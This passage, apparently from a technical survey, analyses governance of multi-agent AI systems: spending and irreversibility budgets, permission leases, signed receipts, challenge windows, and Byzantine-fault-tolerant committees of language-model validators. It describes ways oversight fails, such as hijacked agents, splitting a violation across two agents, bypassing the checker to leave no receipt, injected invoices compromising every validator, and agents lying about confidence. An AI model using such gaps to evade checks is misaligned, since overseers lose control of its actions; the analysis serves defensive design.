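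Agents that delegate work to other agents can split their shares further. Sharma and Shah require the budgets of all the agents working under a parent to add up to no more than the parent has left. If each budget were checked separately, a parent with $300 could give $300 to each of five helpers. They also require the accounting to be atomic, so the parent subtracts one helper's budget before it handles the next request. The parent can do this on one machine, so it needs no vote.

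### A shared budget for effects that nobody can undo

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, gives each agent a budget for irreversible effects. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (impossible to undo). The system adds up an agent's scores, and when the total reaches its budget, the agent must pause and ask a human for permission to continue.

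A running total catches harm that builds up through small steps. Five actions that each score 0.2 use as much of the budget as one that scores 1, so an agent gains nothing by splitting a drastic action into minor ones, if the scores are right. Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements still need calibration against real agents.

A second budget limits the sum of all the group members' totals. In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, and the formation has a collective budget of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the drones can all stay within them and still exceed the collective budget. For example, if each drone used 3.2, the group would reach 25.6.

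Someone therefore has to keep the group's total up to date, and Sahoo gives no method for this. If the drones lose contact with one another, each has only its own total. Splitting the limit would work here too, as it does for the manufacturers. If each of the eight drones gets 3.125, the group can't exceed 25 even if they never communicate, and a drone that needs more could borrow from another's share.

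The engine would have to add a proposed action's score to the drone's total before checking it against the limit. If it checked only the existing total, a drone at 3.1 could take an action that scores 1 and finish at 4.1. Eight drones doing this would reach a combined total of 32.8.

### Permissions that outlive their withdrawal

The main weakness of deciding from a local copy is that the permissions in it can be out of date. Suppose one manufacturer discovers that an attacker has taken over a purchasing agent, and the three firms revoke the agent's permissions. A lease limits how long the agent can keep using them if its engine doesn't receive the revocation.

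With a 60-second lease and one action every 2 seconds, an agent can take up to 30 more actions after the firms revoke its permission, the worst case being a revocation just after a renewal. If the firms expelled a company with 10 agents, those agents could take up to 300 more actions in total. Sharma and Shah give an example of a delegated permission that lasts 5 minutes, long enough for 150 actions at this pace.

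The lease is only the last part of the delay. The parties first have to agree to revoke the permission, and the news then has to reach whoever renews the leases:

total delay ≤ time to agree + time to spread the news + length of the lease

In OpenAgenet, a revoked listing disappears from searches only after the discovery nodes have synchronised. Jinliang Xu timed how long new listings took to appear when the services ran on three machines. The median was 17.9 seconds for a batch of 30 and 488 seconds for a batch of 2,000. Those times include registering the listings, so a revocation might spread faster. But if the manufacturers needed 1.82 seconds to record a decision, as in the Agent-OSI test, and another 17.9 seconds to spread it, a 60-second lease would bring the total delay to almost 80 seconds, in which the agent could take about 40 actions.

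Shorter leases reduce the exposure, but agents must renew more often and can't work for as long when the issuer is down. The table assumes that each of the manufacturers' 30 agents renews halfway through its lease.

| Length of lease | Most actions one agent can take after revocation | Renewals per hour for the group | Outage that every agent can outlast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 21,600 | 5 seconds |
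| 60 seconds | 30 | 3,600 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 360 | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 60 | 30 minutes |

With a 4-second lease, each agent would renew every 2 seconds, or once per action, and might as well ask for permission each time.

A 60-second lease gives little protection against a longer outage. If the issuer failed for ten minutes, the agents would have an average of 45 seconds left on their leases when the outage began, and about 8,300 of the group's 9,000 actions would still be blocked. The agents would need 20-minute leases to keep working throughout the outage, but a hijacked agent could then take up to 600 actions. No single lease length works well against both long outages and hijacked agents.

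The firms can set different lease lengths for different actions. Sharma and Shah recommend short-lived permissions with a live check for high-risk actions. A manufacturer could give its agents one-hour leases for holding stock and changing delivery dates, 30-second leases for small payments, and no lease for paying a new supplier. An outage would then stop payments within 30 seconds while most other work continued.

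Sahoo's drones follow a similar rule. A drone that misses one of the check-ins scheduled every 15 minutes may take only reversible actions until it is back in contact. This restricts it more than carrying on as normal would, but less than failing closed.

Split budgets also limit what a revoked agent can do before its lease expires. The hijacked purchasing agent may have 30 actions left, but it can't spend more than the rest of its $300. Its peers have to check that it is still in good standing before they lend it money, or it could borrow $200 from each of several agents that haven't received notice of the revocation. The firms also have to wait for its lease to expire before they give its unspent share to another agent. Otherwise both agents could spend the same money.

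A spending limit does not prevent other kinds of damage. In 60 seconds the agent could cancel 30 orders or send the firm's price list to 30 competitors without spending anything. For actions like these, the firms would need a cap on irreversible effects, a shorter lease or a live check.

All of this relies on the engine's clock. If the clock runs 6 seconds slow over a lease, the agent gets three extra actions. If an attacker controls the machine the engine runs on, the lease may never expire. Whoever receives the agent's requests, such as a supplier or bank, should therefore also check the expiry time and refuse expired permissions. This protects the firms even when the agent's own engine fails to enforce the lease.

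### Harm in small permitted steps

Agents can together do something the rules were meant to prevent, even when every local check works properly and uses up-to-date rules. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the violations organisations worry about often involve a sequence of steps, as when Tallam's agent reads a confidential document and then tries to send a message outside the company.

When one agent takes both steps, its own engine can catch this. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the engine can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched, instead of rereading the agent's whole history each time. In their example rule, the risk score for sending anything outside is that value divided by the top of the scale. If the most sensitive data an agent has touched is rated 3 out of 5, the score would be 0.6, and the engine might request human approval.

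Two agents can divide the steps of a violation between them. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution with an advisory agent and a trading agent, which an information barrier is supposed to keep apart. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's answer may leave the advisory agent with information from both sides of the barrier, even though each agent has stayed within its own permissions. An engine that has access to only one agent's path can't detect this, so their barrier rule uses the shared record.

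Engines in different firms could exchange their running values and merge them without a vote. To merge two values for the highest sensitivity seen so far, an engine takes the larger one, regardless of the order in which the messages arrive. But an engine should allow an email only if nobody has touched the data. By the reasoning of the CALM theorem, it can't confirm this until it has received the values from all the other engines, and before then it may allow an email that should be blocked.

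The firms could attach labels to the data. If one manufacturer's agent passed a customer list to another's, the list would carry a label marking it as customer data, and the second manufacturer's engine would block any attempt to email it outside. This needs no shared record, but every engine must pass the labels on without removing or changing them. The labels must also stay attached when language models summarise or reword the data. An agent might turn the list into a paragraph about "our contacts in Leeds", and the label would help only if the software copied it to everything the agent wrote after reading the list.

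Risk tiers have the same gap. Suppose the manufacturers put every purchase over $400 to a vote and leave smaller ones to the local engines. A fraudster sets up a fake packaging company and offers each of the 30 agents a good deal at $300. Each purchase fits within the agent's share and is too small to require a vote, so the engines could follow the rules correctly and the group could still lose its entire $9,000 for the day.

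A limit of $1,000 for any new supplier would stop most of this, but the firms can't usefully split it 30 ways, because $33 each would buy very little. They could make one engine responsible for each new supplier and have the other agents check with it before buying, which takes one request and one reply. All three firms would then have to trust that engine for that supplier, and nobody could buy from the supplier while the engine was down. If they didn't trust any single engine, they would have to put purchases from new suppliers to a vote, whatever the amount.

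The firms could also share their purchase records every minute and look for suspicious patterns. Thirty orders to an unknown company would stand out at once, but the agents would already have placed them, and the loss would depend on whether the group could still cancel them.

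## Hybrid designs that act first and settle afterwards

If the manufacturers can still cancel the 30 orders from the fake packaging company, spotting the fraud a minute late does them little harm. Some designs depend on this kind of repair. They let work proceed at once, and a network confirms, disputes or records it later. Engineers call this optimistic execution because it relies on most work being sound. The agent doesn't have to wait while validators vote or a block fills, but a bad action can take effect before anyone objects.

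### AgentCity's output buffer

AgentCity, in which agents vote on rules that smart contracts then enforce, works this way. Ruan and Zhang reason that waiting for a block at every step would make long jobs impractical. Their system splits a job into tasks and keeps a map of which tasks need the results of others. Each task goes through five stages:

1. A smart contract assigns the task to a piece of software, after checking that the software matches the version the agents approved.
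2. The software does the work immediately, off the blockchain.
3. A local store, the buffer, holds the output while the system sends the blockchain a transaction marking the task as complete.
4. Once the blockchain confirms the transaction, the buffer releases the output to the tasks that need it.
5. The customer receives the final result only after the blockchain has confirmed every task and a filter has checked the result against the project's safety rules.

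Ruan and Zhang estimate that confirmation would normally take 0.25 to 2.2 seconds on Base, a rollup that produces a block about every 2 seconds. It could take 6.2 seconds if the system had to resubmit the transaction with a higher fee. If the transaction fails, the system tries again after 30 seconds, 2 minutes and 8 minutes, then marks the task as failed so that another agent can take it over. If the rollup goes down, the software finishes the tasks it can and the buffer keeps the results. After 30 minutes, all work halts until a person has reviewed it.

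The buffer stops a bad result from spreading. Suppose one agent collects freight quotes and another picks the cheapest. If the quotes fail their check, the second agent never receives them.

But the second agent has to wait even when the quotes are fine. In a job of 200 tasks that each need the previous result, the system would wait for the blockchain 200 times. By Ruan and Zhang's estimates, the manufacturers' 400-second job would take between 450 and 840 seconds, which may be no faster than asking for approval before every action. The design saves time mainly when tasks can run at the same time. An agent that requests quotes from 20 freight companies at once waits for about one confirmation instead of 20.

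The buffer stores what the software returns, such as a list or a report, but it can't undo effects outside the system, such as an email sent to a supplier or an invoice paid during the task. The manufacturers could let their agents compare prices this way, but they would have to place the order after the final release.

Confirmation is also only as reliable as the check behind it, and AgentCity uses three kinds of check. If a program can verify the answer, as with a sorted list, the software supplies a proof. If answers vary, as with a demand forecast, three programs might do the same task, and the system accepts the result if they roughly agree. A person has to approve written advice or a public statement. Repeating a task is useful for calculations but dangerous for actions, because if three programs were each told to order a pallet, they would order three pallets.

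Before releasing a project's result, the system compares its own log with the blockchain. If a task appears in only one of them, the system suspends the project until a person has investigated. Ruan and Zhang describe the buffer, the retries and this comparison as planned features, so the delays are estimates and nobody has tested how often the two records would disagree.

### One hour to object

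A system can accept a result provisionally, so that the next task doesn't have to wait, and give others a fixed time, called a challenge window, to prove the result wrong. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) presents a rollup design for agents with a one-hour window, compared with the seven days it gives for existing rollups of this type.

In the first version of AGNT2, a single machine called the sequencer puts the agents' requests, replies and payments in order and updates their balances. Every 10 minutes, or more often when traffic is heavy, the system posts a fingerprint of the new balances and other records to a main blockchain. The data behind the fingerprint must already be available for download. Anyone can rerun the batch and submit a fraud proof if the result differs. If the proof succeeds, the sequencer loses its deposit and the system reverses the settlement. If nobody proves a fault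 within an hour, the record stands. The scheme needs only one honest watcher, but that watcher must be online and able to get the data.

Ruan and Zhang chose the hour by adding up how long an honest watcher would need.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Download the data | 1–5 minutes |
| Rerun the batch and compare | Under 1 minute |
| Build the proof | Under 1 minute |
| Get the proof onto the main blockchain | Under 5 minutes |

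They estimate the total at 8–12 minutes in a bad case. An hour is five to seven times as long, which leaves time for a data outage or a restart of a watcher's machine. On a main blockchain with faster finality, they think 10–15 minutes would be enough.

The calculation assumes that the main blockchain accepts the proof within five minutes. An attacker who could keep the proof out for an hour, perhaps by flooding the blockchain with transactions that pay higher fees, could get a false record accepted. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that congestion and data outages need more study before anyone sets the window for real use, and specify a 24-hour window for a test network.

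Settling a dispute could also take longer than raising it. In one version of the procedure, the two sides repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of computation until only one step is in dispute, and the main blockchain then checks that step. A batch of 250,000 operations would need about 18 rounds. If each round took five minutes, the dispute would last 90 minutes, so the one-hour window would be long enough to lodge an objection but not to settle it.

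AGNT2 has a separate four-hour window for pairs of agents that deal with each other often. A manufacturer's agent and a freight agent could each put down a deposit and then exchange signed messages directly, without the sequencer. Each message is numbered and shows both balances, and the pair can report up to 1,000 exchanges in one transaction. If the freight agent disappears, the manufacturer's agent can close the account alone by submitting a balance that both have signed. The freight agent then has four hours to replace it with a signed balance that has a higher number. Ruan and Zhang allow longer here because both agents' software might be offline at once.

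A fraud proof can show that a record broke the ledger's rules, for example by releasing a payment before the seller had replied. If a service always gives the same output for the same input, anyone can also check its output by rerunning it. But a language model may answer differently on a second run, and a different answer doesn't prove that the first was wrong. If an agent orders 900 boxes when the warehouse needs 90, and the payment follows the rules, a challenger has no fault to prove. Ruan and Zhang leave disputes about the quality of an agent's work to future research.

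### What the AGNT2 prototype measured

Ruan and Zhang built parts of AGNT2 and ran them on a local test blockchain. Opening a direct account between two agents took 94 milliseconds and closing it took 85, excluding network delay. They also tested a smart contract that holds the money for a job until every agent involved has signed. The contract passed all 16 tests, including tests that it rejected invalid signatures and let the buyer reclaim the money after a time limit.

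At the fee level and currency price Ruan and Zhang assumed, this contract would cost about $1.02 for a job with one agent and $3.29 for a job with ten. A firm might accept $1.02 on an $80 purchase, but paying it on all 1,296,000 of the manufacturers' daily actions would cost $1.3 million, against a spending limit of $9,000. Even at a tenth of the fee, which they consider achievable on a rollup, the contract would make sense only for purchases.

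They also simulated a method for processing unrelated requests in parallel. With 10,000 artificial requests, it was about 40 times as fast as processing them one by one. But in recordings of agents working in three popular software frameworks, one set had nothing to run in parallel and the other two allowed speed-ups of only 1.2 and 2 times. These agents spent most of their time waiting for one another, so shorter waits between steps would help them more than a faster network.

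The main processing layer doesn't exist yet. Its target of 300,000–500,000 transactions a second is a design estimate, and Ruan and Zhang expect today's data storage networks to limit it to between 10,000 and 100,000. They also haven't built the software that would judge fraud proofs, so nobody has tested whether a watcher could catch a false record within the hour.

### Undoing an hour of work

Each of the manufacturers' agents takes 1,800 actions an hour, and the group takes 54,000. A rollup can restore account balances after a fault in the ledger, but if an agent reports a false stock figure at the start of the hour and nobody discovers it until the end, the firms have to find and repair everything their agents did because of it.

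Finding it all could be difficult. AGNT2 requires every reply to name the request it answers, which would help the firms follow a chain of transactions. But if an agent read the false figure and then decided to buy from someone else, the ledger might not connect the purchase to that figure.

How much of the damage the firms can repair depends on the kinds of action involved.

| Kind of action | Example | Repair |
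|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Putting stock on hold | Release the stock |
| Compensable | Ordering a pallet of boxes | Cancel for a fee, or return or resell the boxes |
| Irreversible | Sending a price list to a competitor | None, though a court might award damages |

Database designers call a chain of steps a "saga" if each step has a matching repair. If the fifth step fails, the system runs the repairs for the fourth, third, second and first steps, in that order. Repairs can also fail, for example when a supplier refuses a return, so a saga doesn't guarantee that everything ends up as it was.

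AGNT2 applies a similar idea to money. A customer can hire several agents on all-or-nothing terms, with payments provisional until the whole job succeeds. If one step fails, the customer gets all the money back. Ruan and Zhang claim that this removes the risk of part-payment for the customer and of part-delivery for the hired agents. The second claim is hard to accept, because if a freight agent books a lorry and a packaging agent then fails, the freight agent has worked for nothing and may owe the haulier a cancellation fee.

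The same action can also become harder to undo over time. A supplier might let the group cancel an order free of charge for half an hour, charge $20 after that, and refuse once it has printed the firm's logo on the boxes. Acting first is therefore safe only if:

time to find the fault + time to undo the action < time during which it can still be undone

A one-hour window would suit orders that the group can cancel within a day, but not goods that leave the warehouse after 20 minutes. For those, the firms would need to check the order beforehand or use a supplier that agrees to wait.

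Repairable actions can still be expensive in bulk. Suppose the false stock figure leads to 60 orders of $100 each. If the group cancels 40 for free, pays $20 each to cancel 15 and can't recover the money for the last five, it loses $800.

### When a stake is large enough to deter

If some damage is beyond repair, the designers want agents' owners to have a reason not to cause it. Like AgentCity, AGNT2 takes deposits and confiscates them for misconduct. When agents act first, a dishonest one can repeat a trick many times before anyone notices, so the expected penalty has to exceed everything it could gain in that time:

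chance of being caught × stake lost > gain per action × actions before detection

Suppose an agent with a $1,000 stake can gain $1 by cheating on each of the 1,800 actions it takes in an hour, and keeps the money when caught. Cheating would pay even if the agent were certain to lose its whole stake. With a 40% chance of being caught, the stake would have to exceed $4,500 to make cheating unprofitable.

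The agent's possible gain also isn't limited to its share of the budget. If a competitor would pay $50,000 for the firms' price lists, a $4,500 stake would do little to deter the agent from selling them.

Stakes that do cover the possible gain can be very large. For high-risk tasks in AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang set the stake at about 3.76 times the value of the project, which includes a threefold safety margin. An agent working on a $100,000 project would have to lock up about $376,000. At an interest rate of 10% a year, this would cost its owner about $103 a day. If the manufacturers treated each day's $9,000 as one such project, each of the 30 agents would need a stake of $33,840. Together, the stakes would come to just over $1 million and cost about $278 a day. Ruan and Zhang concede that stakes on this scale may leave the work to wealthy operators, and they suggest letting small operators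 pool their money.

Confiscating a stake doesn't automatically repay the victim. In AgentCity, half the confiscated stake goes into an insurance pool and half to the system's treasury, and a person has to approve each insurance claim. A stake also does less to prevent honest mistakes than to deter deliberate misconduct. An owner with money at risk may test an agent more carefully, but the agent can still misread an order.

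### Signed receipts

The firms have to establish what happened and which rules allowed it before they can undo an action or punish anyone for it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each decision. Its framework, AgentBound, checks actions before they run, as a local policy engine does. Partners take no part in that check, but they can use the receipt to verify it afterwards.

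AgentBound checks three sources: the permissions that the owner gave the agent, the owner's signed rules of conduct, and the target website's description of what the action does and whether it can be reversed. Each source produces a result of permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest result. In one example, an agent's permissions allow it to launch an advertising campaign, but its owner's rules require a review, so a person has to approve the campaign.

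The receipt for that decision would include the proposed action, the three answers and the outcome. It would also identify the exact permissions, rules and website description that AgentBound used, with a hash of the rules. The agent signs the receipt first. The AgentBound service then signs all of it, including the agent's signature and the final decision, so any later change would invalidate a signature.

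A third party can replay the decision in three steps:

1. Check both signatures with the signers' public keys.
2. Fetch the versions of the permissions, rules and website description that the receipt names, and check the rules against their hash.
3. Run the action through them again and compare the answer with the one on the receipt.

The replay works only if somebody keeps every old version of the rules.

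A manufacturer that controls both keys can rewrite a receipt and sign it again, as it can with the signed logs that local engines keep. Its partners need evidence of the original that the manufacturer can't alter.

### Anchoring the receipts

Kaul and colleagues assume that receipts go into a log that nobody can rewrite, and anchoring is one way to approximate such a log. The firm hashes each receipt, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one 32-byte fingerprint remains. It then publishes the fingerprint on a blockchain. If the firm later changes any receipt, the receipts no longer match the published fingerprint.

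The manufacturers could cover an hour's 54,000 receipts with one blockchain transaction, and no agent would have to wait for it. To prove that a particular receipt was in the batch, the firm would supply 16 other hashes, totalling 512 bytes. A partner could combine them with the receipt and check whether the result matched the published fingerprint.

Until the fingerprint appears, the firm can still rewrite the receipts. Ruan and Zhang give a simple formula for this exposure in AgentCity:

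unanchored actions = actions per second × seconds between anchors

At 15 actions a second, the manufacturers would have up to 150 unanchored actions if they published every 10 seconds, and up to 54,000 if they published every hour.

Anchoring shows that a record hasn't changed, but the record may have been incomplete from the start. An agent that bypasses the checker and pays directly through the bank leaves no receipt. Kaul and colleagues state that their framework doesn't cover such actions. A firm could also leave receipts out before publishing the fingerprint. Numbering the receipts would expose gaps in the sequence, but not actions that were never numbered.

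The receipt may also contain false information. Suppose a rule allows a purchase only if the agent is at least 90% confident, and the agent wrongly reports 95%. A replay would use the same 95% and approve the purchase again. The receipt records the decision but not its result, so it can't show whether the supplier delivered the goods.

The partners can catch some omissions by comparing receipts with records that the firm doesn't control, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices. An invoice with no matching receipt would reveal an order that bypassed the checker. These comparisons wouldn't catch an unreported email.

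AgentBound has no published test results. Kaul and colleagues define a benchmark to measure how often the framework makes the right decision, how many forbidden actions get through and how much delay it adds, but leave the experiments for later.

### Proving a calculation without repeating it

To replay a decision, someone must see the inputs and do the work again. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) compares three ways for a smart contract to accept a result without recalculating it. The paper focuses on DAOs, where complex calculations cost too much to run on a blockchain. For example, the lending system Compound is run by more than 165,000 token holders, who can delegate their votes. It is impractical for a smart contract to trace long chains of delegation to work out who controls how many votes.

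| Method | How it works | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | A sealed part of a processor runs the program and certifies which program it ran | The manufacturer, and the processor's resistance to attack |
| Staked operators | Several operators run the program, and the contract accepts a result if enough of them agree, such as three of five | That too few operators collude to reach the threshold |
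| Zero-knowledge proof | The operator supplies a mathematical proof that the calculation is correct | The proof system and the program it applies to |

In Hartnell and Battaglia's example with staked operators, the contract penalises anyone whose result differs from the accepted one, so three colluding operators could make the two honest ones lose their stakes. Hartnell and Battaglia want inputs and code to be public so that outsiders can dispute a result, but then someone must again watch the results and have time to object.

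A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. The manufacturers could each keep their purchases private and still prove that the combined total was under $9,000. The smart contract could accept the result as soon as it had checked the proof, without a challenge window. But the proof would show only that the sum was correct for the purchases entered, so it would still pass if a firm left one out.

The main drawback is that producing a proof takes much more computing than doing the calculation. In *AGNT2*, Ruan and Zhang choose challenge windows over proofs for this reason. They consider proofs affordable for a financial system that handles 10,000 transactions a second, but not at 500,000 without specialised hardware. This is a judgement rather than a measured price. The manufacturers' 15 actions a second are far below both figures, so volume alone probably wouldn't rule out proofs for their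 spending total. Changing what the system proves can also require a new setup, so proofs suit fixed rules better than rules the firms revise every week.

Hartnell and Battaglia mention one network already in use, TrustGraph, in which more than 65 experts take part in governance through scores based on who vouches for whom. It shows that people can run this kind of calculation off a blockchain and use the results, but it does not show that the method would withstand operators who collude for money.

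Proving what a language model did is much harder than proving a sum, because a large model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each word it produces. Even if such proofs became easy to produce, they would show only that a particular model produced the order for 900 boxes from a particular input, and the firms would still have to find out that the warehouse needed 90.

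## Whether fault tolerance holds when the voters are language models

A spending rule that checks only whether the money is available would allow an order for 900 boxes when the warehouse needs 90. Somebody has to judge whether the order makes sense, and people can't review every doubtful action, so several designs use a committee of language models. These designs take their guarantee from Byzantine fault tolerance, and it holds only while fewer than a third of the committee is faulty.

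The guarantee applies only while fewer than a third of the voters are faulty, and it doesn't establish how likely that is. Engineers expect ordinary machines to stay below this limit because separate machines tend to fail for separate reasons. Copies of one language model can all fail on the same sentence, which would put the faults over the limit at once.

### Seven validators running one model

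Suppose the manufacturers run seven validators, which can survive two faults, and attackers have a 5% chance of compromising each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that three or more fall is:

1 − (0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ + 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose all seven validators run the same model, and there is a 5% chance that someone finds an input that compromises it, such as an invoice with hidden instructions. That input would compromise all seven, so the risk is 5%, the same as with a single validator, and adding more copies doesn't reduce it.

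| Validators | Faults survived | Chance of too many faults, if independent | If one input compromises them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 31 | 10 | About 1 in 6 million | 5% |

Adding a second model doesn't solve the problem. If four validators run one model and three run another, compromising either model produces at least three faulty validators, and the chance that at least one of the two models is compromised is almost 10%. The faulty validators couldn't approve a forbidden purchase alone, because approval takes five votes, but they could block every decision. The 3f+1 rule applies to models as it does to machines, so tolerating one compromised model takes at least four models, with no more than two of the seven validators on each.

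Validators can agree on a wrong answer even when none of them is faulty. If they all take a price from a supplier's website and the website is wrong, they will agree on the wrong price.

### Getting honest models to agree

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language-model agents can agree on a number when none of them has a reason to prefer a particular one. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it proposes a number to all the others, explains its choice, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counts as a success if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

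The agents ran on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Over 600 runs with no hostile agents, they reached valid agreement only 41.6% of the time.

| Runs without hostile agents | Ended in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that hostile agents might be present | 59.1% |
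| Qwen3-14B, not told this | 75.4% |

The warning about hostile agents was enough to make honest ones slower to agree. This is a problem for anyone designing an open network, where validators have to expect dishonest peers.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. The success rate collapsed with just one hostile agent, even though that agent had to send everyone the same message. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule probably contributed, because with four hostile agents among 12, stopping takes eight votes, so every honest agent has to vote to stop in the same round.

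Ordinary software could solve the version without hostile agents in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly reports that language-model agents can fail to agree even when well under a third of them are faulty, although classical theory guarantees that an algorithm exists for reaching agreement under those conditions.

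These results are a good reason not to let models negotiate an agreement among themselves. They are weaker evidence against systems such as TRUST and AgentCity, where models produce the opinions but software counts the votes, so models that keep changing their answers can't stall the count. The experiment also used one family of small models and one hostile strategy, with 25 runs per setting, and newer and larger models may well do better.

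### Six bad agents out of seven

If software counts the votes, the result depends on how good the votes are. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, claim that language-model agents can reach the right answer when six out of seven (85.7%) are malicious. The classical limit is two malicious agents out of seven.

The CP-WBFT method weights agents by confidence. Each agent answers a question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties, so one confident agent can outvote six hesitant ones.

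Zheng and colleagues measured each model's confidence either by asking the model to state it or by training a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The table gives the results when all seven agents could communicate directly and six were malicious.

| Confidence measure and task | Agents right at first | Agents right at the end | Group's answer right |
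|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, school mathematics | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Stated, safety questions | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| Internal, school mathematics | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Internal, safety questions | 14% | 100% | 100% |

The result doesn't break the one-third limit, because the "malicious" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside one GPT-4o-mini, and they didn't lie about their confidence. In the first row, 70% of the initial answers were right. Even if the one good agent never made a mistake, the six malicious ones must have been right about 65% of the time, which is more often than real attackers would be.

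The questions also favoured the method, because Zheng and colleagues picked ten per task that strong models tended to get right and weak models tended to get wrong.

The one-third limit concerns whether honest members agree with one another whatever the liars do, which is automatic when only one agent is honest. Zheng and colleagues also defined success differently, by whether the group's chosen answer was correct. When they arranged the agents in a chain and used the internal measure, the chosen answer was right every time, although only 43% of the agents held it at the end.

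The finding is still useful. Classical protocols assume that a validator can't tell a lie from the truth by looking at it, but a competent reader can check a sum, so one agent with the right working might persuade six others. It is harder to check whether a new supplier is honest. In an open network, the confidence scores would also come from machines that rivals control. A hostile owner could state any confidence it liked or supply false data about its model's internal activity.

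### When the bad agents claim to be certain

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against adversaries that returned wrong answers and reported full confidence. Most tests had four strong agents, two weak but honest ones and one adversary, well within the classical limit. The last had four strong agents and three adversaries.

They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which agents ignore the confidence that others report. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards up to three of the worst if it rates them below its own. It then rewrites its answer using the rest. The agents do this six times.

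| Test and strong model | Strong agents' accuracy with CP-WBFT | With SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems, GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 maths contest, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 maths contest, GPT-5.6 Sol, three adversaries | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

One lying agent out of seven was enough to make CP-WBFT fail, and with three it failed even when the agents used a much stronger model. SAC tolerated lying agents far better. It also sometimes improved on the agents' first answers. On 500 maths problems with smaller models, average accuracy rose from about 56% to 62%.

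In the last row, all four honest agents solved every problem before the discussion began, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time. Six rounds of discussion lowered their accuracy to 93%. Discussion can help weak agents, but it also gives an adversary more chances to mislead strong ones.

SAC also takes much longer than a simple vote. With n agents and T rounds, it needs n(1 + 2T) calls to a language model, so seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent simply votes. The agents can work in parallel, but each still has to make 13 calls one after another. At the 3 seconds that TRUST allows for a language-model check, those calls take 39 seconds, during which one of the manufacturers' agents would normally take about 20 actions.

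Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, on groups of seven and nine agents, using questions with known answers. Their method depends on each agent's ability to recognise a good answer, so an overconfident agent may discard its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

### Scoring every answer at once

Replacing a hostile leader takes especially long when each new attempt involves slow calls to language models. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes a leaderless design called DecentLLMs. Worker agents answer the question in parallel, and a separate group of evaluator agents scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it invents facts.

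The system combines the score sheets by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sheets. A few extreme scores shift this point much less than they would shift an average. The system then chooses the answer with the best combined score.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the design got 71 right. Jo and Park estimated scores of 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a simple majority, but they didn't run either system. They assumed that the leader would propose the answer about a third of the way down the evaluators' ranking in the first case and halfway down in the second. The comparison therefore shows that the evaluators' top-ranked answers were better than their mid-ranked ones, but it doesn't establish that the design outperforms either voting system.

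Agreement took about 221 seconds however many agents were hostile. In Jo and Park's simulation, the leader-based systems got slower with each additional hostile agent, assuming the worst case, in which the hostile agents all became leader one after another. A constant time is an improvement over that, but one of the manufacturers' agents would otherwise take 110 actions in those 221 seconds.

Jo and Park also tested collusion, using one question. They started with eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones, which gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to every other. A correct answer still won with six hostile evaluators, but the hostile answer won with seven, although honest evaluators outnumbered hostile ones eight to seven. Six out of 14 is more than a third, but the design assumes that every message arrives by a known deadline, an assumption PBFT does not make.

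### TRUST's independent auditors

The main guarantees in TRUST rest on the assumptions that each language-model auditor errs about 5% of the time, independently of the others, and that none is ever hostile. By contrast, Huang and colleagues allow for up to 10% of human experts to be hostile.

Secret voting stops auditors from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Two copies of a model that receive the same payment request are likely to make the same mistake even if neither sees the other's vote.

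Even a small overlap in the models' errors matters. The earlier committee of five language models needs four votes to approve an action. In the middle row of the table, one harmful request in 100 fools all five models, and their other errors are independent.

| Overlap in the auditors' errors | Harmful actions wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003% |
| A fifth of each auditor's errors are common to all | 1% |
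| All errors are common | 5% |

When the voters share only a fifth of their errors, the committee approves more than 300 times as many harmful actions as it would if their errors were independent.

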